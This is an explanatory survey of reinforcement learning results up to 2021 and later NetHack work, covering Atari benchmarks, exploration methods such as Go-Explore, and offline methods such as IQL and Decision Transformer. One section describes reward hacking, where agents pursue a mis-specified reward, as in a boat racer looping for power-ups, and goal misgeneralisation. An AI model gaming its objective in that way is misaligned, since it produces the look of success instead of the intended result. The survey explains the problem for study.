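# Reinforcement learning in 2021: its main results and the problems they left open

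## Reinforcement learning up to the end of 2020

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. The agent finds out only how much reward followed its actions, sometimes long after the action that mattered, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with the right answer. Deep reinforcement learning combines this approach with many-layered neural networks. Between 2015 and 2020 it produced agents that matched or beat people at many Atari video games and at chess, shogi and Go. These agents needed an enormous amount of practice, in the extreme case the equivalent of about four decades of continuous play for a single game.

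### States, policies and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the setting as a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new observation. For an agent playing an Atari game, the observation is the picture on the screen, the action is a joystick move and the reward is the change in score. One complete game is an episode.

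The usual mathematical description of the loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A single Atari frame does not meet this condition, since a still picture of a ball does not show which way it is moving. Agents therefore commonly use the last four frames as the state.

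A small grid world that Murphy uses illustrates the remaining definitions. It has five cells in a column. The top and bottom cells end the episode, and the agent moves up or down among the three cells between them, numbered 1 to 3 from the top. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. "Always go down" is one policy for the column, and "toss a coin" is another. The return is the sum of rewards from some time t onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

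Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight down from cell 1 collects 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The value function is the return to expect, on average, from a state under a given policy:

V_π(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The three cells have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 under "always go down", but only about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67 under the coin toss, because many walks leave the column at the top or take a long time to reach the bottom. A value therefore depends on both the state and the policy.

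To choose between actions, an agent needs a value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a). The best achievable action values, Q*, satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. For the column with γ = 0.9 the solution is:

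| Cell | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

Going down is best everywhere, and the table shows by how much. The margin depends on the discount γ. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so the only entry above zero is for going down from cell 3. With γ = 1 both moves from cell 2 are worth 1, because an agent that goes up can still turn round and reach the bottom later, and the delay doesn't reduce the value.

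### How agents learn from experience

An agent that knows the transition probabilities can calculate these values directly. Usually it does not know them and has to estimate the values from what happens to it. It could play each episode to the end and average the returns, but returns vary a good deal between episodes and the average settles slowly. The common alternative is bootstrapping: after every step, the agent corrects its estimate for the state it has just left by using its own current estimate for the state it has reached. Q-learning applies the idea to action values:

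Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is the learning rate, and the bracket holds the difference between the old estimate and the new evidence. Suppose that all estimates start at 0, η is 1, and the agent happens to walk straight down from cell 1 three times. The first walk changes only Q(3, down), which becomes 1. The earlier moves led to cells whose estimates were still 0, so the estimates for those moves stayed at 0. On the second walk Q(2, down) becomes 0.9, and on the third Q(1, down) becomes 0.81. The reward's effect on the estimates moves back one cell per walk, which is one reason learning takes so long in a game where hundreds of moves separate a decision from its reward. The agent must also find the reward first, typically by taking a random action a small fraction of the time.

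Experience replay lets the agent learn more from each episode. The agent stores every transition (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) in a buffer and repeatedly trains on samples from it. After a single walk down the column, replaying the move from cell 2 and then the move from cell 1 fills in the values 0.9 and 0.81 with no further play. The method suits Q-learning because Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about the best policy from data produced by another policy, such as an older version of the agent.

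No table could hold an entry for every possible Atari screen, so deep agents instead use a neural network to estimate Q from the screen image. The network trains towards a target that depends on its own output, which is called bootstrapping. Murphy notes that combining bootstrapping with off-policy data and function approximation can make the estimates diverge. A standard remedy is to compute the targets with an older copy of the network that is updated only occasionally.

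Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They write it as a function with parameters θ, define J(θ) as the expected return from the start, and change θ in the direction that increases J: θ ← θ + η∇J(θ). If the only parameter in the column is the probability of going down, raising it from 0.5 to 1 lifts the value of cell 1 from 0.17 to 0.81. A real agent must estimate the gradient from sampled episodes, and the resulting updates make actions more probable when high returns followed them. These methods handle continuous actions, such as the force at a robot's joint, more easily than Q-learning does, but their gradient estimates are noisy and many of them need fresh data from the current policy. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by learning a value function alongside the policy and using it as a baseline.

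All of these methods can run model-free, which means that the agent never learns to predict what its environment will do. A model-based agent fits a world model, an estimate of the transition probabilities and rewards, and uses it to plan or practise. In the column, six trial moves (up and down from each of three cells) are enough for a complete model, and the agent can then calculate the whole table above without taking another step. This makes model-based methods attractive when data is scarce. But a learned model is never exact in a complicated environment, and its errors compound when the agent predicts many steps ahead.

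### Atari games as a yardstick

Most of the comparisons between agents in this period used the Arcade Learning Environment, a 2013 collection of Atari 2600 games from which 57 became the standard set. Raw scores differ wildly from game to game, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalised score is

(agent − random) / (human − random)

where "random" is the score of random play and "human" that of a human tester. Random play comes out at 0 and the tester at 1, or 100%.

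The human-normalized score has no fixed maximum, and how far an agent can exceed 1 varies widely between games. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) report in *Agent57* that random play in Skiing scores −17,098.1, the human −4,336.9 and a perfect run −3,272, which gives the perfect run a normalized score of about 1.08. In Beam Rider, one agent of the time had a normalized score of about 275. A mean over games can therefore be high even if the agent fails completely at several of them, and even a median ignores how bad the worst games are. To address this, Badia and colleagues also cap each game's score at 1 before averaging. They acknowledge that the human baseline may understate what people can do.

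*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Atari 100k, the most widely used test of learning from little data. It allows 100,000 agent steps per game on 26 games. Each chosen action repeats for four frames, so the budget is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours at 60 frames a second. The games are those on which either the paper's own agent or Rainbow, an established model-free agent, did better than chance within that budget. This selection makes the test easier than the full set of Atari games and leaves out games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward is hard to find.

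Their agent, SimPLe, learned to predict the game's next video frames and then practised in the game it predicted. It took about 15 million simulated steps and 100,000 real ones. In most games it learned faster than the model-free agents in the comparison. But other researchers then retuned Rainbow for training on little data, and Kaiser and colleagues report in their revised paper that SimPLe and the retuned Rainbow each won 13 of the 26 games. With two hours of real play, SimPLe's best run out of five beat the average human score in only six games.

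### The landmark agents, 2015 to 2020

Results were far better with larger budgets. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which the London company DeepMind published in *Nature* in February 2015, combined Q-learning with a neural network that received only the screen and the score. DeepMind used the same design and settings for all 49 games tested, but trained the network separately for each game. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 of the games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level on more than half. Its play can therefore fairly be called "human-level" on many of the games but not all. Experience replay was essential, and performance fell sharply when the researchers switched it off.

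DQN trained for 200 million frames per game, or 38.5 days of play according to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021). Some papers give 50 million because they count the agent's decisions. *MinAtar* (2019) explains that the agent makes one decision every four frames. Training on all 49 games took 9.8 billion frames, which *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) converts to about 5.2 years of experience.

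AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. It was given the rules of each game, so it could simulate future moves exactly. A network suggested moves and estimated the likely result from each position, and a tree search used these outputs to explore possible continuations. The network was then trained to match the search's better move choices and the results of the games. Self-play supplied as many games as the computers could run, but the method relied on an exact simulator, which few problems outside board games have.

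MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), removed that requirement by keeping the tree search but running it inside a learned model. One part of the network turns the observations into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. A third estimates the policy and the value from any hidden state. The model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies accurately, so the hidden state need not resemble the screen or the board. Unlike SimPLe, MuZero therefore does not have to predict every pixel.

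MuZero was not given the rules, yet it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On the 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times the human tester's, but it used 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of play. A variant that re-ran its search on games it had already played scored about seven times the human score with 200 million frames, the same number DQN used. In 2021, a further modification reached human-level average scores after two hours of play.

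MuZero had a high median score, but it passed the human tester on only 51 of the 57 games, and in Venture it did no better than random play. Agent57, from March 2020, was the first agent to pass the tester on all 57. Badia and colleagues trained a family of 32 policies, some with a large extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and others rewarded mainly for the score. A separate controller learned which policies to use, and so adjusted both the weight given to novelty and the discount factor to each game. Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion, or about 41 years of play, to pass it in the last game, Skiing. Skiing gives its reward only at the end of the run, so the agent has to work out which gate, missed long before, added to its time.

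*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) found that the largest number of frames used per game grew 450-fold between 2015 and 2020, while the number needed to reach a fixed median score halved every 10 to 18 months over a similar period. Dorner roughly estimated that about half of the progress in top scores came from using more data and the other half from better algorithms and more computation. Fast simulators had made it practical to use the extra data. DQN's 200 million frames took 9.5 days to process, while MuZero's 20 billion took 12 hours. Physical robots cannot speed up their experience like this.

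Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, rebuilt Agent57 to learn from far less data. Their version passed the human tester on all 57 games within 390 million frames, about 75 days of play. They also argued that the Atari 100k budget leads researchers to favour games where exploration is easy, since nobody knows whether an agent can learn the hardest games from scratch in two hours.

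### Data, new situations and intended goals

These records mostly concern how much data an agent needs. Two separate questions are whether an agent copes with situations it did not meet in training and whether it pursues the goal its designers intended. An agent can do well on one of these three counts and badly on another. In the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018), then a researcher at Google Brain, criticized deep reinforcement learning on all three.

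He pointed out that Rainbow needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to bring its median score up to the human level in games that most people pick up within minutes. DQN's median never reached that level. He accepted that the amount of data doesn't matter in games, where data is easy to generate, but thought it did matter for most real-world problems. The successes he listed fit that view, because nearly unlimited experience was available in most of them.

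His complaint about new situations was that researchers habitually tested agents in the same environment they had trained in. Nothing a DQN learns in mastering one game can be expected to help it play another. Even small changes within a game could hurt performance. In one of his experiments, an agent learned to play a simple two-player game very well against a perfect opponent, but did worse against an imperfect one. More training of the same kind does not obviously fix this problem, and even an agent that needs very little data could have it. By 2020, researchers had begun to measure it with test suites such as Procgen, whose games generate new levels.

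Specifying the goal is a separate problem, because an agent can learn quickly, cope with every new situation and still do the wrong thing. Irpan described two examples. In a boat-racing game, the agent earned more by collecting power-ups repeatedly than by finishing the race. A robot arm that was supposed to lift a block tipped it over instead, because its reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face. This can easily happen in the column of cells too. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 1 for each entry into cell 3 to speed up learning. With γ = 0.9, finishing from cell 3 is worth 1, while stepping back to cell 2 and returning forever is worth about 4.7, so the best policy under the new reward never finishes.

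Irpan thought such reward hacking less common than plain failure to learn, as when a simulated runner settled into moving along on its back because it had never discovered anything better. His examples did not cover another failure, in which the reward is correct throughout training but the agent still learns something else. If the rewarded cell is always at the bottom, an agent that has learned "go down" behaves exactly like one that has learned "go to the rewarded cell", and earns the same reward. It becomes clear which of the two the agent has learned only when someone moves the reward to the top. Researchers later named this failure goal misgeneralisation.

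## February 2021: exploring when rewards are rare

An agent that chooses each step in the column of cells by coin toss reaches the rewarded end on one walk in four, and it can start learning from there. In many other tasks, random actions almost never lead to a reward. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, take another ladder down, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to get a key. The player loses a life by falling or touching the skull.

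If each random choice is workable with probability p, an agent completes a chain of n choices with probability pⁿ. Suppose, generously, that half of the available actions are workable at every point. A chain of 20 choices then succeeds about once in a million tries, and a chain of 40 about once in 1.1 trillion. DQN's 50 million decisions per game allow 1.25 million attempts at the longer chain, with about a 1 in 900,000 chance of even one success. Until the first success, every reward is 0 and every estimate in Q-learning stays at 0, so the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another.

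A designer can add intermediate rewards, but these invite reward hacking and can also mislead the agent. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. A reward for getting closer to the machine may lead the robot into a dead end. An agent that explored well enough could learn from a reward given only for arriving.

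### Novelty bonuses and the noisy screen

The usual approach before 2021 was to pay the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a small world it can count its visits to each state and receive a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so deep agents need a substitute for the count. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used two neural networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change, and turns each screen s into a list of numbers. The second, g, trains to reproduce that list on the screens the agent sees. The bonus is the remaining error:

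bonus(s) = ‖f(s) − g(s)‖²

The error is small on familiar screens and large on new ones. An agent given this error as a bonus beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Burda and colleagues believed it was the first to do so. It occasionally finished the first level.

Other methods reward the agent for failing to predict what it will see next, but the simplest of them fail when the agent sees random noise. If a pixel turns black (0) or white (1) at random, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time, however long the agent trains. A screen of 1,000 such pixels gives a bonus of 250 at every step, while the bonus for an ordinary corridor falls towards 0 as the agent learns to predict it. The agent therefore gets the largest bonus by staying in front of the screen. Researchers call this the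 noisy-TV problem.

One attempted remedy was to predict only those features of the scene that help to identify the agent's own actions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this failed when experimenters gave the agent a remote control for the television, because its own actions then produced the noise. An older idea, from 1991, is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the error itself. The noisy pixel then earns no reward, since its error never falls. According to the survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, measures of learning progress handle randomness well but are hard to implement, and researchers have not tried most of them on Montezuma's Revenge.

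Random network distillation does not predict the future. A television that switches at random between ten pictures soon stops producing a bonus, because the trained network g learns all ten. Pure static is harder for g because every picture is new. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out another weakness, unrelated to noise, which is that g eventually becomes accurate enough for the bonus to disappear. Even so, exploration rewards remained in use, including in XLand, DeepMind's simulated game worlds of July 2021.

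### How Go-Explore works

Ecoffet and colleagues, whose paper *Nature* published in February 2021, attributed poor exploration to two other failures. The first they called detachment. Suppose that two corridors lead from the starting point, and the agent explores half of the left one before it happens to switch to the right one. When it comes back, the near half of the left corridor no longer gives a bonus, so nothing leads the agent to the unexplored half. The second failure, derailment, happens when an agent's random actions stop it from returning to a distant place. If one action in twenty is random and every random action is fatal, a return journey of 100 steps succeeds 0.6% of the time.

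Their method, which they had first presented in the preprint *Go-Explore* (2019), separates returning from exploring. It keeps an archive of visited situations, grouped into "cells", and repeats a simple cycle:

1. Choose a cell from the archive at random, with higher odds for promising ones. At the beginning the archive holds only the start of the game.
2. Return to that cell. In the main version, the program simply loads a saved state of the game, so the return cannot fail.
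3. Explore from there with 100 random actions. Each has a 95% chance of repeating the one before, which keeps the agent moving in a consistent direction.
4. Assign every screen on the way to a cell. Add new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to a known cell if the new route is shorter or scores more.

In the chain of 40 choices, saving the game after every 10 would reduce the average number of tries from 1.1 trillion to 4 × 1,024, or about 4,100. The reduction is smaller in practice, because the program can't identify in advance which cells lead to a reward and spends time on many that don't.

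In the version without knowledge of the particular game, a cell is a group of screens that look the same after the program has turned them grey, shrunk them and reduced the number of shades. Too much shrinking puts every screen in one cell, and too little gives each its own. The program therefore tests different settings on a sample of recent screens and keeps the one with the highest value of

H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

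Here n is the number of cells a setting produces, and T is the target number. H measures how evenly the screens spread over the cells, and it equals 1 when the spread is perfectly even. Producing four times the target number of cells halves a setting's value.

This first phase yields a sequence of button presses that works only if the game repeats itself exactly. A second phase, robustification, turns it into a policy. The agent starts near the end of the recorded route and practises until it does about as well as the recording, then moves its starting point back a little and repeats the process until it starts from the beginning. During training, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one ("sticky actions"), so memorising the sequence is not enough.

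Ecoffet and colleagues did this for eleven games that were known for difficult exploration or in which earlier agents still fell short of people. The final policies beat the average human score in all eleven. Five of them are:

| Game | Best earlier agent | Average human | Go-Explore policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,463 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 69,571 | 95,756 |
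| Skiing | −10,386 | −4,336 | −3,660 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 12,326 | 19,671 |

The comparison leaves out Agent57 because it was tested without sticky actions. Agent57 had already outscored the human tester on every game. Private Eye remained hard for agents trained on little data. Later in 2021, one agent reached human-level average scores after two hours of play but scored close to zero on Private Eye.

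Scores rose much further when the researchers defined cells by facts about the game: the room, the player's position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys held. The policies then averaged 1,731,645 points in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of 1.2 million, and 102,571 in Pitfall, where the maximum is 112,000.

Go-Explore also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, with a reward only for success. After robustification, the arm succeeded in 99% of trials. PPO, a standard policy gradient method, found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based novelty bonus and the same cells as Go-Explore also found none, although it had 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration phase. This is good evidence that Go-Explore succeeded because it remembers cells and returns to them, and not only because of how it defines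 them.

### Resets and hand-chosen cells

One objection is that an agent in the real world could not load a saved game. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that most important applications of reinforcement learning train in simulators, and that any simulator can save its state. The finished policies play without loading saved games.

They also built a version that explores without resets. It trains a policy to return to a chosen cell by following the best known route, one cell at a time. The same policy can help with exploring, because an agent that has learned to cross an obstacle doesn't have to rediscover how by chance. This version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall. Both scores are far above the human scores and were still rising when training stopped, but they are far below the scores with resets.

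The other objection is that some of the cells rely on extra facts about the game. Ecoffet and colleagues tested the version without resets only with such cells, so the paper does not show how well an agent would do with neither resets nor those facts. They regard the facts as easy to supply, since small hand-written programs could read them from the screen. Cells made by shrinking the screen need no knowledge of the game, but they work best when similar-looking screens are similar situations, as they usually are in a game with fixed rooms. A patch of static could fill the archive with worthless cells, which would be another form of the noisy-TV problem. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest learning the cells instead, but leave this to future work.

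### The NetHack Challenge

An archive of rooms from one game is of little use in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, because every game has a new dungeon. Death is also permanent. To win, or "ascend", a player must go down about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and return to the surface. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, by Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), describes a competition to write or train a program that could do this.

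Entrants could use any method. The organisers gave programs the full keyboard of 113 actions and rotated the starting character, so a bot that could play only a strong fighter would do badly. They ranked entries by number of wins, then median score, then mean score. The competition lasted 144 days and drew 483 registered entrants and 631 submissions. In the final test each submission played 4,096 games.

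No program came close to winning the game. Hand-written bots took the first three places, led by AutoAscend with a median score of about 5,300, just above what players consider a beginner's score. That was nearly three times the median of the best neural entry, and the best single game by a hand-written bot scored about five times as much as the best by a neural one. These scores understate the gap, because the winning "neural" entry, RAPH, used a trained network only for fighting and hand-written rules for exploring, eating and managing its equipment.

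Hambro and colleagues describe several advantages that hand-written bots had over learning agents in NetHack. Programmers could build their knowledge of the game into a bot, but nobody had a good way to give a learning agent the contents of the NetHack wiki. Programmers could also write whole strategies. The bot AutoAscend, for example, explores a level until a monster appears, then fights it, interrupting the fight to heal in an emergency. A learning agent has to discover such routines from single keystrokes and rare rewards, and when it dies, it has to work out which decision, made much earlier, caused the death.

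The median score was also a poor guide to progress. Winning games by humans average about 7 million points, but a program can raise its score without getting nearer to a win. Some entrants kept their characters on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters, and many of these characters starved.

### NetHack from 2022 to 2026

Rewarding only the win would remove that problem, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that wins are too rare for an agent to learn from. Researchers have instead looked for better substitute rewards. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for revealing new parts of the map. They trained a controller to combine this reward with four others and to change the mixture during play. The other four were for going back up a level, eating, gaining experience and finding better armour. A second policy chose the keystrokes.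 Over 40 billion steps, the agent did better than standard methods and was the only one to visit both early branches of the dungeon often.

Matthews and colleagues concluded that the controller probably helped by improving exploration, rather than by planning further ahead. They varied its discount factor and found little effect. The agent still beat plain PPO when the controller's discount factor was close to 0.99, a horizon of roughly 100 steps, and PPO's was 0.9995, a horizon of roughly 2,000.

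Many recent results use a measure from *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing language models. The measure is based on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level a program reaches. It uses records of human games to estimate how often players who got that far went on to win. A score of 20% therefore means that an estimated 20% of those human players won, and the program's own chance of winning may be far lower.

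Vladislav Kurenkov of the Russian research institute AIRI told Kommersant in *Открытый код — то, что остается после закрытого ИИ* that AutoAscend reaches about 8% on a progress scale. A network trained to imitate 100,000 of AutoAscend's games did worse than the bot. In September 2026 a reinforcement learning agent reached 17%, the first to overtake AutoAscend since 2021. Kurenkov put language models that play directly at 13%, but warned that these figures come from different dungeons and different numbers of games.

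Single games have gone further. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best previously published game by a language model, at 20.6%. They gave the older GPT-5.6 a log of everything it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code. Its best first game reached 25.7%. When it played five games in a row and kept the log, the best game in each set of five averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. The best result of all was 40.8%. The five games used the same random seed, so some of the gain may come from remembering a particular dungeon, much as Go-Explore does.

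Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, tested models on new games each time. After every ten games, a model could revise its notes and tools, but its weights stayed fixed. The mean score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000 over 40 rounds. The other five models showed no reliable improvement, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420, although it had improved more efficiently than any other model on board games.

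Language models have done much better on some other tests of exploration. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, with few rewards along the way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. In October 2026, four agents running Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft by writing 2,783 short programs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. They died 605 times but could continue in the same world each time. In NetHack, death ends the game, and Kurenkov knew of no system of any kind that had won it.

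## June 2021: learning from recorded data

The agents described so far collected their own experience. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded experience, such as the logs of a factory robot, without any new interaction. This is useful when an untrained agent's mistakes would be expensive or dangerous. The simplest approach is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. A clone is rarely much better than the people or programs that made the recording, so researchers want methods that can do better. Three influential ones appeared in June 2021, and a fourth followed in October.

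### Why value learning fails on a fixed dataset

Q-learning can learn from another policy's data, but its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), causes a problem when a recording is the only data. The maximum covers every available action, including actions that never occur in the recording.

For example, a state might have two actions, A and B. A is worth 1 and occurs many times in the recording, so the network estimates it correctly. B is worth 0 but never occurs, so the recording can't correct the network's estimate of it. If that estimate is equally likely to be 2 or −2, the maximum is too high half the time. An estimate of −2 leaves the maximum at 1, but an estimate of 2 raises it to 2 and the agent chooses B. The maximum therefore averages 1.5 instead of 1, even though the estimates of B are right on average. The error also affects the estimates of earlier actions. With γ = 0.9, an unrewarded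 action that leads to this state should be worth 0.9, but its estimate becomes 1.8 when B's is 2.

An agent that could act would try B, receive nothing and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't try B, so it never corrects the estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and measured its effects on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two copies of an actor-critic agent learned from the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other did much worse in every trial. In another, an offline agent was given a million recorded steps by a trained expert. It soon preferred actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

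Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy called BCQ, in which one network suggests actions similar to the recorded ones and the agent picks the suggestion with the highest estimated value. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from 2020, lowers the value estimates of actions outside the data. It became the main baseline for comparison in 2021.

### TD3+BC and Implicit Q-Learning

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest change that would make an ordinary agent work offline. They took TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, and added a behaviour-cloning term to the policy's objective. The policy π maximises the average over the recording of

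λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action. The Q term favours actions with high estimated values, and the squared term penalises distance from the recording. They set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, so that multiplying all rewards by ten would not upset the balance. Their only other change was to rescale the state measurements.

Fujimoto and Gu tested the resulting method, TD3+BC, on D4RL, a 2020 collection of standard datasets where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. They used 15 datasets, which came from three simulated walking robots and ranged from random to expert behaviour. TD3+BC averaged 65.3 and CQL 51.0, although the CQL code they ran scored below CQL's published results. Training TD3+BC took 39 minutes, compared with more than four hours for CQL. Fujimoto and Gu also found that with every offline method they examined, including their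 own, the trained policy's performance varied widely from one episode to the next. A policy with a reasonable average could therefore still fail badly on some attempts.

The cloning term also limits the agent when the recorded actions are poor. Suppose an action a has value −a², so the best action is 0, but the recorded actions centre on 2. The objective is then highest at a = 2/(1 + λ), which is halfway between the two when λ = 1. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same kind of compromise in a trained agent with two-dimensional actions.

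Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoided the guesses altogether. Their method, IQL, never asks for the value of an action outside the recording. It trains a state value V alongside Q by minimising two losses:

L_V = E[ℓ(Q(s, a) − V(s))], with ℓ(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| u²

L_Q = E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²]

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, the loss ℓ weights errors in both directions equally, and V settles at the average value of the recorded actions. With τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V is too low as when V is too high, which pushes V towards the value of the best recorded actions. Statisticians call the result an expectile. For a state with two equally common recorded actions, worth 0 and 1, V settles where 0.9(1 − V) = 0.1V, so V = 0.9.

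As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action, however rare that action is. For any fixed τ, though, V is lower when that action is rarer. If the action worth 1 makes up 1% of the records, V is about 0.08 with τ = 0.9 and 0.5 with τ = 0.99. Training becomes harder as τ nears 1, so Kostrikov and colleagues chose τ by task, using 0.7 for walking and 0.9 for mazes.

The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving each a weight of exp(β(Q − V)). With β = 3, the action worth 1 has about 20 times the weight of the action worth 0. If both are equally common in the recording, the policy chooses the better one about 95% of the time. In a small U-shaped maze, IQL learned a near-optimal policy from one good route and 99 random walks.

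### Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, did without value estimates. They used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and trained it to predict the next action in a recorded sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. The sequence is

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

where R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, the undiscounted return from step t. In the column of cells, a walk straight down becomes "1, cell 1, down, 1, cell 2, down, 1, cell 3, down". A walk that leaves at the top immediately becomes "0, cell 1, up". A network trained on both walks predicts "down" after "1, cell 1" and "up" after "0, cell 1".

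For a choice between separate actions, such as joystick moves, training minimises the average over recorded steps of

−log π(aₜ | R̂ₜ, sₜ, and the preceding returns-to-go, states and actions)

For continuous actions, the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action. The network's input is a limited stretch of the recording, 30 steps in most of the Atari games. To use the network, a person specifies a desired return. After every step, the program subtracts the reward just received, so the target is always the return that remains to be earned. The procedure never takes a maximum over estimated values, so the agent does not seek out actions whose values are overestimated.

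Chen and colleagues tested Decision Transformer on four Atari games, using 500,000 of the 50 million steps that a DQN agent had recorded during training. In human-normalised percentages, it scored 267.5 in Breakout against CQL's 211.1, but only 15.4 in Qbert against 104.2. The two were close in Pong and Seaquest. On nine D4RL walking datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 to CQL's 63.9. But Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out that the CQL scores came from an older version of the datasets, which generally gives lower results. On the version used for Decision Transformer, CQL averaged 77.6, so Decision Transformer no longer led.

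Decision Transformer had a clearer advantage when rewards came late. In one task, an agent passes through three rooms and earns a reward at the final door only if it picked up a key in the first room. After training on 1,000 random walks, Decision Transformer succeeded 72% of the time and CQL 13%. When Chen and colleagues moved all of Hopper's reward to the last step, CQL's score on one dataset fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's stayed at about 107. CQL learns by bootstrapping, which has to pass a late reward back through every intervening step, whereas Decision Transformer's return-to-go includes that reward at every earlier step.

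However, behaviour cloning on only the most successful episodes is simpler and shares this advantage. It did almost as well as Decision Transformer in the key task, with 70%, and cloning the best 10% of the data averaged 74.0 on the nine walking datasets. It did far worse on the small Atari datasets, scoring 28.5 in Breakout, which suggests that Decision Transformer also learns something useful from the less successful episodes.

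*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduces the Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states and rewards as well as actions. The model divides the range of each measurement into intervals and represents each interval by a token, the unit that a language model processes. For a robot with 11 measurements and 3 motors, each step takes 15 tokens, including one for the reward. Training maximises the sum of the log-probabilities of all these tokens, each given the tokens before it.

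The trained network is therefore a world model as well as a policy, and the agent can plan with it. The agent extends several possible futures at once, keeps those with the highest predicted reward plus return-to-go, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again. Because the network proposes the actions in these futures, those actions tend to resemble the recorded ones. Janner and colleagues reported an average score of 78.9 on the nine walking datasets. For a simulated humanoid, predictions 100 steps long looked the same as real movement. But choosing a single action could take several seconds, which is too slow to control most machines in real time.

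### When a high return was luck

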